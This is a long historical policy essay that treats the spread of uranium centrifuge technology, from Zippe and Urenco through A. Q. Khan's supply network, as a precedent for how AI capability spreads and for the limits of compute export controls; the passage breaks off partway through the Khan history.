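# The spread of uranium centrifuges as a precedent for the spread of AI capability

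## Uranium enrichment, AI training and the comparison between them

The gas centrifuge is a fast-spinning cylinder that separates the isotopes of uranium, atoms of the same element that differ slightly in weight. Nuclear power companies depend on it for reactor fuel. It can also produce uranium for the core of a nuclear bomb, far more cheaply than the plants it replaced and in buildings that are much easier to hide. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) traces its spread from the Netherlands to Pakistan and on to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Governments tried to stop that spread with secrecy, export controls and inspections, and they have done so for long enough that we can judge the results. This history is relevant to artificial intelligence because the most capable AI models are also held at first by a few rich organisations, and the cost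 of matching any given model also falls with time.

### Why the material is the hard part

A state that wants its first nuclear weapon needs a design, a core of fissile material (material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction), explosives and electronics to set off the core, and a way to deliver the weapon. The design is a lesser obstacle. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Going Nuclear* (2001), most states could design an early-generation bomb, and some American college students have produced plausible blueprints from unclassified information. The non-nuclear parts are harder. Iraq had worked on them for several years without success when the Gulf War began in 1991. But both the Carnegie Endowment and Wood and colleagues rank the fissile material as the hardest part to obtain.

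A nuclear weapon can be made with either plutonium or uranium. Plutonium forms inside a reactor, and because it is a different element from the uranium around it, chemists can separate it from the used fuel by well-established methods. However, the fuel is so radioactive that the work requires heavy shielding and remote handling. Uranium is mined and needs no reactor, but only 0.7% of it is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is about 1% heavier and almost identical chemically. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009) describes enrichment as the main barrier between natural uranium and a weapon.

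Low enriched uranium contains less than 20% uranium-235, and ordinary power reactors burn fuel of 3.5 to 5%. Highly enriched uranium (HEU) contains at least 20%, and weapons typically use about 90%. The gap between fuel and bomb looks wide in percentages but is much narrower in terms of work. Natural uranium has about 7 atoms of uranium-235 in every thousand, and an enrichment plant in effect strips away the others:

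| Material | Share of uranium-235 | Uranium-238 atoms left for every 7 of uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 0.7% | 993 |
| Reactor fuel | 5% | 133 |
| Lower limit of HEU | 20% | 28 |
| Typical weapons uranium | 90% | about 1 |

By the time the material is fit for a reactor, 860 of the 993 unwanted atoms have gone. The count is only rough, because real plants lose some uranium-235 along the way and the effort per atom varies, but it helps explain recent news from Iran. *A primer on uranium enrichment as Iran's nuclear program faces scrutiny* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) covers the stock of uranium that Iran held before the United States and Israel went to war with it in February 2026. It reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the world's nuclear inspectorate, judged this stock to be a short technical step from weapons-grade.

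No technical feature limits an enrichment plant to making reactor fuel. Scott Kemp, a co-author of the 2008 article, told students at MIT in 2025 that any device that can separate isotopes can keep enriching to weapons level. Supplying a reactor also takes a larger plant than supplying a bomb. Wood and colleagues estimate that a centrifuge plant that fuels a single commercial reactor could make enough highly enriched uranium for dozens of weapons a year. Specialists use the term "breakout" for a state using a declared civilian plant to make bomb material before others can respond.

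### The treaty and the inspectors

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is a bargain between five states with nuclear weapons and the many without. The five (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) had all exploded a nuclear device before 1967. In UNODA's text, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, they promise not to hand over weapons or help others make them, and the other members promise not to acquire any and to accept inspection. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. No article forbids a state without weapons from enriching uranium, provided that the purpose is peaceful and inspectors have access. This mattered little while only the nuclear powers and their close allies had centrifuges. None of the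 five has disarmed, and Wood and colleagues described many governments as weary of giving up sovereign rights for non-proliferation. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) reports that the members' conference of May 2026 ended in deadlock over Iran, after deadlocks in 2015 and 2022.

The IAEA, founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, checks that states keep their promise to use nuclear material peacefully. Its statute, which the agency's safeguards glossary, IAEA (2022), summarises, gives it two tasks that can conflict. It must spread the benefits of atomic energy and ensure, as far as it can, that its own help serves no military purpose. By its own count, it had inspection agreements in force with 191 states at the end of June 2025. It cannot force a state to comply, but its Board of Governors can refer a case to the United Nations Security Council, as it did with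 Iran in the 2000s, and governments then decide what to do. Each state, not the IAEA, is responsible for guarding nuclear material against theft.

The agency does this checking through safeguards, a system of accounting and inspections that ordinarily resembles a financial audit. A state reports what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors compare those reports with the plant's records, verify the material and take samples. Between visits, the agency relies on tamper-proof seals and cameras. According to the IAEA's overview, inspectors on routine visits may go only to "strategic points", the places through which material should flow. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, nearly 1,400 cameras and more than 24,000 seals in 2025.

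Inspectors plan this work around the "significant quantity", roughly what a state would need for one bomb after losses in manufacture, and the time a prepared state would need to turn its material into bomb parts. The IAEA sets the significant quantity at 25 kg of uranium-235 in the form of HEU. The conversion time is 7 to 10 days for HEU metal and 3 to 12 months for low enriched uranium. Safeguards deter diversion because a state that diverts material risks being found out early enough for others to act, but they do not physically prevent it. If a plant lets a state break out within days, diplomats may have no time to respond even when inspectors see everything, and inspectors have no accounts to audit at a secret plant. The Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement modelled on a 1997 IAEA text, later widened what a state must declare and where inspectors may go.

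### How developers train and run an AI model

A modern language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. A program feeds the model a passage of text, withholds the next word, compares the model's guess with the real one, and calculates how much each weight contributed to the error. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. After trillions of words, the model has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning. Developers then train it on examples of good answers and on tasks, such as programming problems, that a computer can grade.

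The arithmetic runs on specialised chips, thousands of them working together in a data centre. Training compute is the total number of calculations, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb for language models is:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of word-pieces in the training text

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion word-pieces therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model's performance also depends on the algorithms, meaning the design of the network and the training procedure. When researchers find better algorithms, the same performance takes less compute, which is called an increase in algorithmic efficiency.

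Running the finished model takes much less compute. The weights stay fixed, and each word-piece of an answer takes about 2 FLOP per weight. Training the example model used as much compute as writing 30 trillion word-pieces of answers would. A group that could never afford to train the model can therefore afford to run it, if it can get the weights. The weights are a computer file that thieves can copy, and some developers publish theirs as open-weight models for anyone to download. Heavy use is still expensive, because a company that serves millions of people, or sets thousands of copies to work on one problem, needs a data centre for that as well.

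### What the two fields have in common

Uranium enrichment and AI training are both costly processes that turn a fairly common raw material, ore or text, into a product that is much easier to use than to make. At first, only a few actors could afford either process. A government that wants to limit the capability will naturally try to control a scarce input, which is enrichment equipment for uranium and advanced chips for AI. The same control stops fewer people as the process gets cheaper.

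A little arithmetic shows how the control loses force. Suppose that a certain level of AI performance takes an amount of training compute C today, and that better algorithms halve the requirement every h years. A control that holds a rival to a smaller amount B delays the rival by

h × log₂(C / B) years.

Limiting the rival to a tenth of the compute delays it by the time the compute requirement takes to halve 3.3 times. That is a little over three years if each halving takes a year, and 20 months if each takes six months. Limiting the rival to a hundredth only doubles the delay. The formula assumes that the control does not leak and that the rival learns of every improvement at once, so real delays could be shorter or longer. It also leaves out the leader, who can use the same improvements to pull further ahead. The delay is most valuable when the danger is falling behind a rival, since the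 lead may survive. If the danger is that the rival reaches a fixed level of capability, as with a first bomb, the control only postpones it.

### Equipment, knowledge and visibility

"The barrier fell" can mean that the equipment became cheaper, that people needed to know less, or that outsiders became less likely to notice the work. These changes can happen separately, and they weaken different controls.

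Enriching uranium now takes far less equipment than it once did. At the end of the Manhattan Project, the United States opened K-25, an enrichment plant that used an older method, gaseous diffusion. By Kemp's figures, it covered 44 acres, employed 12,000 people, used three times as much electricity as Detroit and could make enough material for 20 weapons a year. About 2,500 centrifuges in a space the size of a school gymnasium now have the same capacity. In AI, the corresponding barrier is the cost of the chips and electricity needed to reach a given level of performance. That cost falls when chips get cheaper and also when algorithms improve. Export controls rely on this barrier, since they work by making equipment scarce.

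Kemp estimates that countries have taken about two years on average to go from nothing to a centrifuge good enough for a weapons plant. Australia was the slowest, taking about six years with at most six engineers, none of whom had experience in the field. These figures cover only the time to a working design, not the building of a plant, and the average leaves out programmes that never got that far. A working design also doesn't guarantee machines that last. Japan built a large commercial plant, and almost all of it eventually broke down. The evidence is therefore good that a small bomb programme needs only modest expertise, but much weaker that an industrial one does. In AI, know-how spreads through published papers and staff who change employers. Open-weight models go further, because they give recipients the product of training without the skill behind it. Secrecy can slow the spread of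 know-how through papers and staff, but not the spread of model weights that are already public.

A plant like K-25 was hard to miss, but Kemp lists long delays in detecting centrifuge programmes. American intelligence took 34 years from the first Soviet centrifuge plant to conclude officially that the Soviet Union had centrifuges, about 21 years to discover China's programme and 16 to discover Libya's. Iran began in 1985, and the Americans found out around 1991 by watching people involved in the programme rather than by detecting the machines. The public learned of it only in August 2002, as Wood and colleagues recount. Some of the delay in the Soviet case had little to do with the technology, since many American analysts could not believe that the Soviets had moved on from gaseous diffusion. The list also leaves out any programmes that nobody has found, so it cannot be used to estimate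 the odds of discovery. Still, the delays are a problem for inspectors, who must first know where to look. An AI developer could hardly hide a data centre that uses as much power as a city, but a training run on a hundredth of the chips could pass for ordinary computing, and so could a copied model on rented machines.

All of these obstacles to building centrifuges had shrunk greatly by the end of the twentieth century, yet new weapons programmes became rarer. Kemp counts about 25 since 1940, or one every three years, but only about one every six years since 1990. He attributes the decline to national ambitions settling down, which would mean that controls explain only part of it. If some controls did hold back states that could by then have built centrifuges, those are the ones worth studying for AI, to identify which they were and whether the reasons they worked also apply to AI.

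## What physics and early government studies said about centrifuges

For about twenty years after the Second World War, few people expected a new nuclear power to get its bomb material by enriching uranium. Krass (1983) recalls in *Uranium Enrichment and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation* that gaseous diffusion seemed the only practical method, and that most people assumed only the wealthiest industrial countries could afford it. The centrifuge made that assumption obsolete, and a short calculation shows why. Officials in Washington understood the consequences by 1960, about twelve years before Pakistan set out to build a bomb.

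### The arithmetic of separation

Gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge both work on uranium hexafluoride, a uranium compound that easily turns into a gas. A diffusion plant pumps the gas against a porous barrier. Molecules with uranium-235 weigh 349 atomic mass units and those with uranium-238 weigh 352, so the lighter ones move slightly faster and pass through at a slightly higher rate. Even with a perfect barrier, that rate is at most about 1.004 times the rate for the heavier ones, which is the square root of 352/349.

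In a centrifuge, the heavier molecules crowd towards the wall of the spinning cylinder. Wood and colleagues give the strength of this effect, before any refinements, as

exp(ΔM v² / 2RT),

where ΔM is the difference in molecular weight, v is the speed of the wall, T is the temperature and R is a physical constant. Because the speed is squared inside an exponential, a faster machine separates much better. Nature fixes the ceiling for diffusion, but engineers can keep raising the figure for centrifuges.

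The separation factor, α, measures how much one stage of a plant achieves. It is the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 in the enriched stream that leaves the stage, divided by the same ratio in the depleted stream. Diffusion reaches at most 1.004 and centrifuges typically 1.2 to 1.5. The two ranges may look close, but the effect compounds from stage to stage. Natural uranium has a ratio of about 0.0072, and weapons uranium has a ratio of 9 (90% against 10%), which is about 1,260 times higher. If each stage multiplies the ratio by α, the number of stages is at least

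ln(1,260) / ln(α).

| Method | Separation factor | Minimum number of stages |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | 1.004 | about 1,800 |
| Centrifuge, low end of the range | 1.2 | about 39 |
| Centrifuge, middle of the range | 1.3 | about 27 |
| Centrifuge, high end of the range | 1.5 | about 18 |

The formula gives a minimum because it ignores the product that a working plant must draw off. Wood and colleagues put the real number at 30 to 40 stages for a first-generation centrifuge, so the rough calculation is about right. However, each stage needs many centrifuges side by side because one machine handles so little gas. Even a small bomb programme has to build hundreds or thousands of centrifuges that all work.

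### Breakout and hidden plants

A plant with few stages can change its product quickly because each centrifuge holds very little gas. Wood and colleagues estimate that a stage takes less than an hour to flush. A plant that has been making reactor fuel can therefore feed its own product back in and start producing weapons-grade uranium within days, which leaves diplomats little time to respond to a breakout.

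How much weapons-grade uranium a plant can make also depends on the material it starts with. Gilinsky and Hoehn (1969) calculated in *The Military Significance of Small Uranium Enrichment Facilities Fed with Low-Enrichment Uranium*, a study for the Pentagon by the research institute RAND, that a country starting from reactor-grade uranium has only about 15 to 30% of the enrichment work left to do. Their example was a plant just large enough to refuel a power station for a city of 300,000 people. It could make about 220 kg of 90% enriched uranium a year from natural uranium, or nearly 1,500 kg from uranium already enriched to 4%. By the IAEA's measure of 25 kg of uranium-235 per bomb, those amounts are enough for about 8 and 53 bombs a year.

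The larger figure assumes that the plant's owners can rearrange it freely. Reaching it would use up 65 tons of 4% uranium, more than six years of the plant's own output, so the country would need a stockpile from somewhere else. In 1968 the United States had offered foreign customers such a stockpile, up to five years' supply, partly to persuade them that they didn't need their own enrichment plants.

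A country might instead build a plant that inspectors know nothing about. Diffusion plants run hundreds or thousands of large compressors and use about 10,000 watts per square metre. Centrifuge plants use about 160, roughly as much as an average food-service building, so infrared cameras cannot pick them out. Most of their pipes run below atmospheric pressure, so very little gas escapes. According to Wood and colleagues, the traces are undetectable more than a few kilometres away. They can help confirm a suspicion about a particular site, but they are no use for searching a country.

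American officials knew most of this early on. In 1961 A. E. Cameron, a chemist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, studied how inspectors might enforce a proposed ban on making fissile material. He rated the chances of finding a deliberately hidden centrifuge plant as "very poor" because it would be small, use little power and hold little uranium, according to a history based on declassified documents (Burr 2015).

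Monitoring the uranium supply looked more promising than searching for hidden plants. Levin, Powers and Von Halle (1964), in *Nth Power Evaluation*, thought that adequate inspection would probably rule out a secret plant in any country without its own ore. But an earlier study from the same office estimated that a small bomb plant needs only about 25 tons of ore a year. A country with a nuclear power programme could divert that much unnoticed. Wood and colleagues later suggested tracking unenriched uranium hexafluoride, to which inspectors had traditionally paid little attention. This would make a hidden plant harder to supply, though it would not reveal the plant's location.

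### Beams, Zippe and the Union Carbide team

Two British scientists, Frederick Lindemann and Francis Aston, proposed separating isotopes by centrifuge in 1919. Attempts failed for more than a decade. Jesse Beams, a physicist at the University of Virginia, succeeded with chlorine in 1934. He realised that heat from outside was stirring the gas and undoing the separation, so he insulated the rotor with a vacuum. By 1941 he and his colleagues had separated uranium isotopes, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

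The Manhattan Project supported Beams's work for a time, but his machines could not run for long without breaking down. The project's director, General Leslie Groves, stopped the work in favour of gaseous diffusion, which was very expensive but more certain to work. Kemp (2009), in *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development*, describes the centrifuge of that time as an immature technology in which the United States had led.

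The solution came from the Soviet Union, which had collected German and Austrian scientists at the end of the war. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian, was in a Soviet detention camp until 1946, when a German physicist had him moved to an institute on the Black Sea. There he worked on centrifuges under another German, Max Steenbeck. A prisoner who later returned to Germany told the CIA that one colleague at the institute had doubted whether industry would ever use centrifuges. But the team eventually built a reliable machine that was far simpler than any the Americans or West Germans were developing.

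The Soviets released Zippe in 1956. American intelligence soon found him, and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American nuclear programme, brought him to Washington for a briefing in 1957. From 1958 to 1960 he repeated his Soviet work in a small laboratory at the University of Virginia, where Beams led the centrifuge research. The United States got the best design of the day by hiring one man, and another government could have done the same.

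In 1960 the AEC asked Union Carbide, which ran its enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, to find out how hard it would be to turn Zippe's machine into a working plant. Within 15 months, a team of no more than 15 people had learned to make every component in-house and had run a cascade at 80% efficiency, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012), which draws on Kemp's research.

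This is the closest thing in the early history to an experiment on how hard centrifuge technology was to develop, and the result suggested that it was not very hard. But the conditions were favourable. The team had Zippe's results to build on, worked for a company that already handled uranium hexafluoride on an industrial scale, and could draw on American industry for whatever it needed. A cascade is also much smaller than an enrichment plant. The experiment showed that a handful of well-supported engineers could master the method, but not how long a poorer country would take.

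### The forecasts of 1960 and 1964

Union Carbide's analysts studied what American officials called the "Nth power" problem, after the unknown number of countries that might one day have the bomb. In *Production of Enriched Uranium for Nuclear Weapons*, Levin, Hatch and Von Halle (1960) considered a plant that could make 50 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for at least one bomb. They estimated that the United States would need four years to build such a plant and produce a weapon, then scaled that estimate to other countries using an index of industrial strength, which combined total and per-person use of steel and electricity. Their 1964 revision kept the original three groups of countries but added the results of three years of centrifuge development by the AEC.

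| Group | Examples | 1960 forecast | 1964 forecast, knowing US work | 1964 forecast, without that knowledge | Outside help needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial | West Germany, Sweden, Japan | 5 years | 5 years | 8 years | None |
| Intermediate | Brazil, Israel, India | 6.5 years | 7 years | 9 years | Some imported hardware and equipment |
| Non-industrial | Egypt, Cuba, Pakistan | 8 years | 9 years | Not possible | Advisers, finished centrifuges and most other equipment |

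Government censors removed the 1964 times from the full study, but the times appear in *Summary Report of Nth Power Probability of Producing Enriched Uranium*, which the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, sent to the White House in 1965.

The numbers in the 1960 report were less exact than they look. The report is dated eleven days after the first of the AEC's two letters requesting it. In a covering letter, the company said it had no special qualification for translating American requirements into those of other countries and had lacked the time for a thorough investigation. The report also assumed that the centrifuge itself already worked and that a country could buy a prototype and copy it. The remaining task was to connect large numbers of machines and control them together, and the company had no indication that anyone had yet run even two connected centrifuges.

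Assessments from 1960 disagreed about whether the intermediate countries could copy a centrifuge. Brazil, one of those countries, had bought three small centrifuges from West Germany in the 1950s. When the AEC briefed Congress in August 1960, Senator Albert Gore Sr. asked whether Brazil was really incapable of reproducing something it had bought. Charles Marshall, the AEC's director of classification, said Brazil could not do it because the machines were hard to make and the Brazilians lacked the knowledge. Six months earlier, the Union Carbide analysts had expected the intermediate countries to copy a prototype with very little development work.

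The 1960 figures should therefore be compared with the 1964 figures for countries that knew about American work, which are almost the same. The revision mainly added an estimate for countries that had to develop the centrifuge alone. The difference between the two 1964 estimates shows the effect that Levin and colleagues expected secrecy to have. It would delay an industrial country by three years and an intermediate one by two, and it would stop a non-industrial country for as long as nobody helped it. They therefore argued for continued classification and for export controls on advanced centrifuges. They worked for an AEC contractor at a time when the AEC already favoured secrecy, and nobody had tested the estimate. Still, it separates what a follower can do alone from what it can do with the leader's knowledge, and any forecast of how quickly AI developers will catch up with the leader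 needs the same distinction.

Cost was the other large uncertainty. In 1960, Levin and colleagues estimated that a non-industrial country would need about $62 million to build a plant with the available centrifuge. With an improved version of Zippe's machine, which they assumed an industrial country could develop by 1963, a plant with the same capability would cost about $12 million, roughly four-fifths less.

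The forecasts described what a sufficiently motivated government could achieve, so they can't be tested against countries that never tried. Of the ten countries the two studies named as examples, three built nuclear weapons. Pakistan used centrifuges for its first bomb, while India and Israel used plutonium. The 1964 study had judged plutonium the surer choice for an intermediate country because the open literature described how to make it, but Israel's programme was already well under way by then.

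The forecasts correctly implied that a non-industrial country would need foreign designs and equipment, as Pakistan did. But the 1960 study predicted that such a country would work with an industrial one, whereas Pakistan got them from a thief and private suppliers, without the consent of the governments concerned.

The forecast timelines look too short for the later programmes that had outside help. Iran began in 1985 and received centrifuge drawings in about 1987, but it did not test its first complete cascade until April 2006, when it made only a minute amount of low enriched uranium. Libya started in the early 1980s and gave up in 2003 with much of its imported equipment still in boxes. Iraq, with help from German engineers, had got as far as testing a machine when the Gulf War began in 1991. Part of Iran's delay was political, since it suspended enrichment for a time under international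 pressure. An index of steel and electricity also does not measure how well a government runs a difficult project or how much it wants the result.

Foreign designs may even have slowed Iran down. Burr notes that Kemp argues Iran would have done better with the simpler Soviet type of machine, while Feroz Hassan Khan, a historian of the Pakistani bomb, believes Pakistani help gave Iran a head start. Kemp has also concluded that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help. If he is right, the 1964 study was too pessimistic about what non-industrial countries could do alone, even though real programmes took longer than it forecast.

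### Secrecy and the founding of Urenco

In 1954 the United States tried to keep centrifuges from Brazil, while the Allies still governed West Germany and could forbid the sale. Brazil obtained three machines a few years later, after the occupation had ended. By 1960 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) regarded the West German programme as the most extensive in the world, and the Germans were publishing their research. The Dutch also had a programme. American secrecy could achieve little while other countries published the same technology, and the AEC estimated that another 20 to 30 countries had the skills to develop it.

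The Americans also could not expect anyone to abandon the centrifuge. A study by General Electric suggested that, within about five years, a centrifuge plant could match the price of uranium from the American diffusion plants. That gave the Europeans a way to stop depending on the United States for reactor fuel. The AEC's chairman, John McCone, and the secretary of state, Christian Herter, decided to ask the West Germans and the Dutch to classify their centrifuge work.

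Some officials had doubts about secrecy. Arthur Hartman of the State Department's European bureau feared that secret nuclear research in West Germany would look like a weapons programme, which the country had promised not to have. He also expected German companies to see secrecy as a trick to protect the American fuel monopoly. He proposed instead an enrichment plant under international control, or development through Euratom, the European atomic energy community.

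An American team visited Bonn, The Hague and London in July 1960. The West Germans were more willing to accept the case for secrecy than Washington had expected, and the Dutch and the British accepted it too. West German law did not let officials classify information that was open elsewhere, so they agreed on the condition that the British and the Dutch also keep their work secret, which the British had already done. The Americans supplied a guide that listed what to classify, and Dutch and West German negotiators agreed to base their own rules on it (Streefland, 2017, *Jaap Kistemaker en uraniumverrijking in Nederland 1945-1962*).

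The campaign for secrecy also drew attention to the technology. An account of the talks in Bonn leaked to a trade newsletter, which infuriated the West Germans, and on 11 October 1960 *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* both ran the story on their front pages. Two days later, the West German government confirmed that it was classifying the research and blamed the Americans for the idea. The Dutch government made its own project a state secret on 10 March 1961, according to Nederlands Tijdschrift voor Natuurkunde's *Het geheim van AMOLF*. The resulting "gentlemen's agreement" was unwritten, and by 1965 the West Germans were still strongly resisting American proposals to formalize it.

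Few of those involved expected the controls to last. McCone told Congress that controlling the secret might be almost impossible, since an industrial country such as Switzerland could develop centrifuges if it chose, but he said it was "worth trying". Privately, he expected controls to work only for a while. The Soviet Union already had the technology, and Steenbeck, who had led the work there, now lived in East Germany. Much of the research had also been published, and the British pointed out that someone could probably use it to make weapons uranium, if inefficiently. Jacob Kistemaker, who led the Dutch programme, agreed that the Germans had published widely but noted that they had not released the practical know-how, which might be the key to restricting the technology.

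The agreement therefore protected future improvements and the know-how for building good machines, but it could not make the basic idea secret again. Secrecy about centrifuges also did not block other routes to the bomb. Marshall was especially worried about China, which he believed would not have gaseous diffusion for many years. The National Security Archive points out that China was already building a diffusion plant.

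Burr reports that only about 600 people in the United States had clearance for centrifuge technology by the end of 1966, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion and around half a million for nuclear weapons. In 1967 the AEC stopped private companies from doing centrifuge research. An AEC task force reviewed the policy at about that time and supported it, but conceded that a country might still make significant progress using unclassified information.

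In Europe, governments had to keep centrifuge technology secret while an industry grew around it. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany drew up a declaration of principles on joint enrichment in November 1968 and agreed in London on 11 March 1969 to set up a company. The next day, according to the anti-nuclear group WISE, the project acquired land at Almelo in the Netherlands for the Dutch pilot plant. The German pilot plant went there too, for political reasons. The three governments signed the Treaty of Almelo on 4 March 1970, and their industrial partners founded Urenco in 1971 to sell enrichment to power companies.

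Critics saw the risk of proliferation before the company existed. In February 1969 a member of the British parliament asked whether the venture would open a loophole for the spread of nuclear weapons, and the prime minister, Harold Wilson, replied that he did not share that anxiety. Gilinsky and Hoehn, who did share it, expected the partners to export small enrichment plants and warned that the Non-Proliferation Treaty would encourage such sales through its promise of peaceful nuclear technology. They suggested that the United States join its allies in a multinational enrichment company and use its technical lead, while it lasted, to win limits on exports.

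Urenco's technology could spread without the export of a plant, because a commercial programme in three countries needed engineers, translators, parts makers and outside laboratories, whose staff had to see at least some of the designs. A veteran of the programme told Nuclear Engineering International that the Dutch partner was in a hurry to install a German machine in the 1970s. The Dutch partner gave extensive access to Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist at one of its contractors, who left for Pakistan with the designs in 1975.

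## How the Khan network and commercial suppliers spread centrifuges

Khan took the designs of European centrifuges to Pakistan, along with a list of the companies that supplied the parts. Pakistan used both to enrich uranium for its bomb. Khan and his business partners later sold the same technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, until a seizure in October 2003 exposed them. Pakistan refused to let foreign investigators interview him, so outsiders rely on inspectors' findings, court cases, suppliers' invoices and a Malaysian police report. The record is far better for Libya than for the other customers, because Libya gave up its programme and showed inspectors what it had bought.

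### Khan in the Netherlands

Khan finished a doctorate in metallurgy in 1972 and that May joined FDO, a Dutch engineering firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. Within a week he was visiting the enrichment plant at Almelo, as Laufer recounts in *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005). He had no clearance for the plant, but his employers let him go there many times. In late 1974 he got the job of translating German documents on two centrifuges, one of them the most advanced of its day, and he spent 16 days on the work without supervision.

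Khan's limited security clearance rested partly on a mistake. FDO obtained it on the grounds that he had lived in Europe for years and had a Dutch wife, but she was a Dutch-speaking South African with a British passport (Breivik and Toft, 2007). Their study for Norway's defence research institute, *The A. Q. Khan network*, draws on press reports and open government documents. It also reports that the plant's staff did not take its strict security rules seriously. Afterwards Urenco blamed FDO, FDO blamed the Dutch security authorities, and the authorities blamed Urenco.

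Dutch intelligence had been watching Khan because he kept asking about technical matters outside his own work. Frits Veerman, an FDO photographer whom Khan had asked for pictures of centrifuges, says he warned his superiors in 1975. That October, after Khan reportedly asked suspicious questions at a trade fair in Switzerland, the Dutch authorities had FDO move him to other work. He left for Pakistan in December.

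American intelligence officers wanted to see whom Khan dealt with, so they persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him. Breivik and Toft place this before he left the Netherlands, while Laufer lists two such requests in the late 1970s and early 1980s. The timing matters because an arrest in 1975 might have kept the designs in the country, but a later one could only have disrupted Pakistan's purchasing.

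Khan offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, in September 1974, four months after India's first nuclear test. Pakistani officials told him to stay where he was and learn more. There is no evidence that Pakistan had planted him at FDO. In 1983 a Dutch court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison for espionage. He won an appeal two years later because the summons had never properly reached him, and prosecutors did not retry him. So no final judgment establishes exactly which designs he took, and accounts still differ.

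### Pakistan's purchases in Europe

Pakistan started buying centrifuge equipment before Khan returned home. In August 1975 S. A. Butt, a physicist at its embassy in Belgium, approached a Dutch company for the electrical equipment that controls centrifuge motors. Pakistani buyers used Khan's list of about 100 companies to reach firms that already supplied Urenco, so they did not have to find manufacturers and teach them the work.

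Most Western countries controlled exports of complete centrifuges and their main parts, but not of simpler components, so firms could legally sell a buyer much of a machine piece by piece. Two Dutch companies sold Pakistan 6,200 unfinished steel tubes for rotors, the cylinders that spin inside centrifuges. The Dutch government asked them not to deliver, but it had no export ban to enforce, and the companies did not want to lose such a large order. In Britain, however, an attempt to buy electrical equipment suited only to enrichment centrifuges prompted an investigation.

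The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1977 and again in 1979 over its nuclear purchases. It waived those sanctions from 1981 to 1989 because it wanted Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan.

Foreign suppliers could not solve all of Pakistan's problems. Khan's laboratory first enriched uranium in April 1978, but its plant at Kahuta did not run fully until 1984. The engineers were under pressure to work fast, and many of their centrifuges broke down. By the mid-1980s, about ten years after its first purchases, Pakistan could make weapons-grade uranium in quantity. This was close to the nine years that Union Carbide's analysts had forecast in 1964 for a non-industrial country with foreign help.

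European prosecutors caught some suppliers without putting them out of business. Henk Slebos, a Dutch businessman, had known Khan since they were students in Delft. Dutch investigators suspected him in 1979 of exporting steel tubes but could not prove it, and in 1983 a court convicted him of sending Pakistan an American electronic instrument. During the 1990s, his firms still sent Pakistan an average of one shipment a week, despite repeated official warnings. In 2005 a court sentenced him to four months in prison and fined him, and he appealed.

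Ernst Piffl, a German dealer, was sentenced in 1998 to almost four years in prison for exporting centrifuge parts to Pakistan. At the end of his trial he let slip that he had been helping German intelligence follow Pakistan's purchases. Even so, Khan kept ordering from Piffl's firm until 2001. The authorities intercepted one of these orders, for bearings that matched the Urenco design Khan had stolen 25 years earlier. By then Pakistan could make centrifuges in large numbers, but it still depended on Europe for some parts.

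Court cases like these are good evidence that a particular person shipped a particular item, but they are a poor guide to the size of the trade because prosecutors could charge only acts that were illegal at the time and that they could prove.

### Iraq's German suppliers

Iraq bought centrifuge technology from other Europeans. Inspectors who searched its nuclear sites after the 1991 Gulf War found machines adapted from Urenco's German designs. Breivik and Toft report that companies and individuals in Western Europe, mainly Germans, had contributed equipment and know-how, and that investigators did not establish at the time where the blueprints came from. German secrecy rules and export licensing failed to prevent this, and outsiders learned the details only because Iraq lost the war and had to admit inspectors on their terms.

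A broad trade embargo was a cruder measure, but it worked better. In 1990 Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer who had supplied Khan since the 1970s, sent goods to the Iraqi centrifuge programme. Jordanian officials impounded them under the United Nations embargo imposed after Iraq invaded Kuwait, according to Albright and Rietz in *Closing the Tinners’ Swiss Criminal Case*. When an embargo covers nearly all trade, customs officers do not need to recognise a centrifuge part to stop it. But few governments would accept the losses from such an embargo except in an emergency such as the invasion of Kuwait.

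Khan may have tried to sell to Iraq as well. In October 1990 an intermediary who said he represented Khan offered Iraqi intelligence a bomb design, help with enrichment, and materials from Western Europe through a company in Dubai. Inspectors found an Iraqi memo describing the offer in 1995, at the farm of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law. The officials in charge of Iraq's bomb programme had suspected a trap but asked for a sample, which they later said never came. Khan and the Pakistani government denied making the offer, and the IAEA could not settle the matter. The memo is reasonable evidence that somebody made the offer, but weaker evidence that Khan authorised it.

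### From buying to selling

In the mid-1980s Khan began ordering about twice as many components as Pakistan's own programme needed. Western intelligence agencies reportedly noticed the extra orders but couldn't explain them, because they assumed he was buying only for Pakistan. At about the same time his laboratory was replacing the P-1, its first copy of a European centrifuge, with the faster P-2. This left him with old machines to sell and suppliers who wanted more business. Christopher Clary concludes in a 2005 thesis, summarised by the Federation of American Scientists, that the sales operation grew out of part of Pakistan's own purchasing network.

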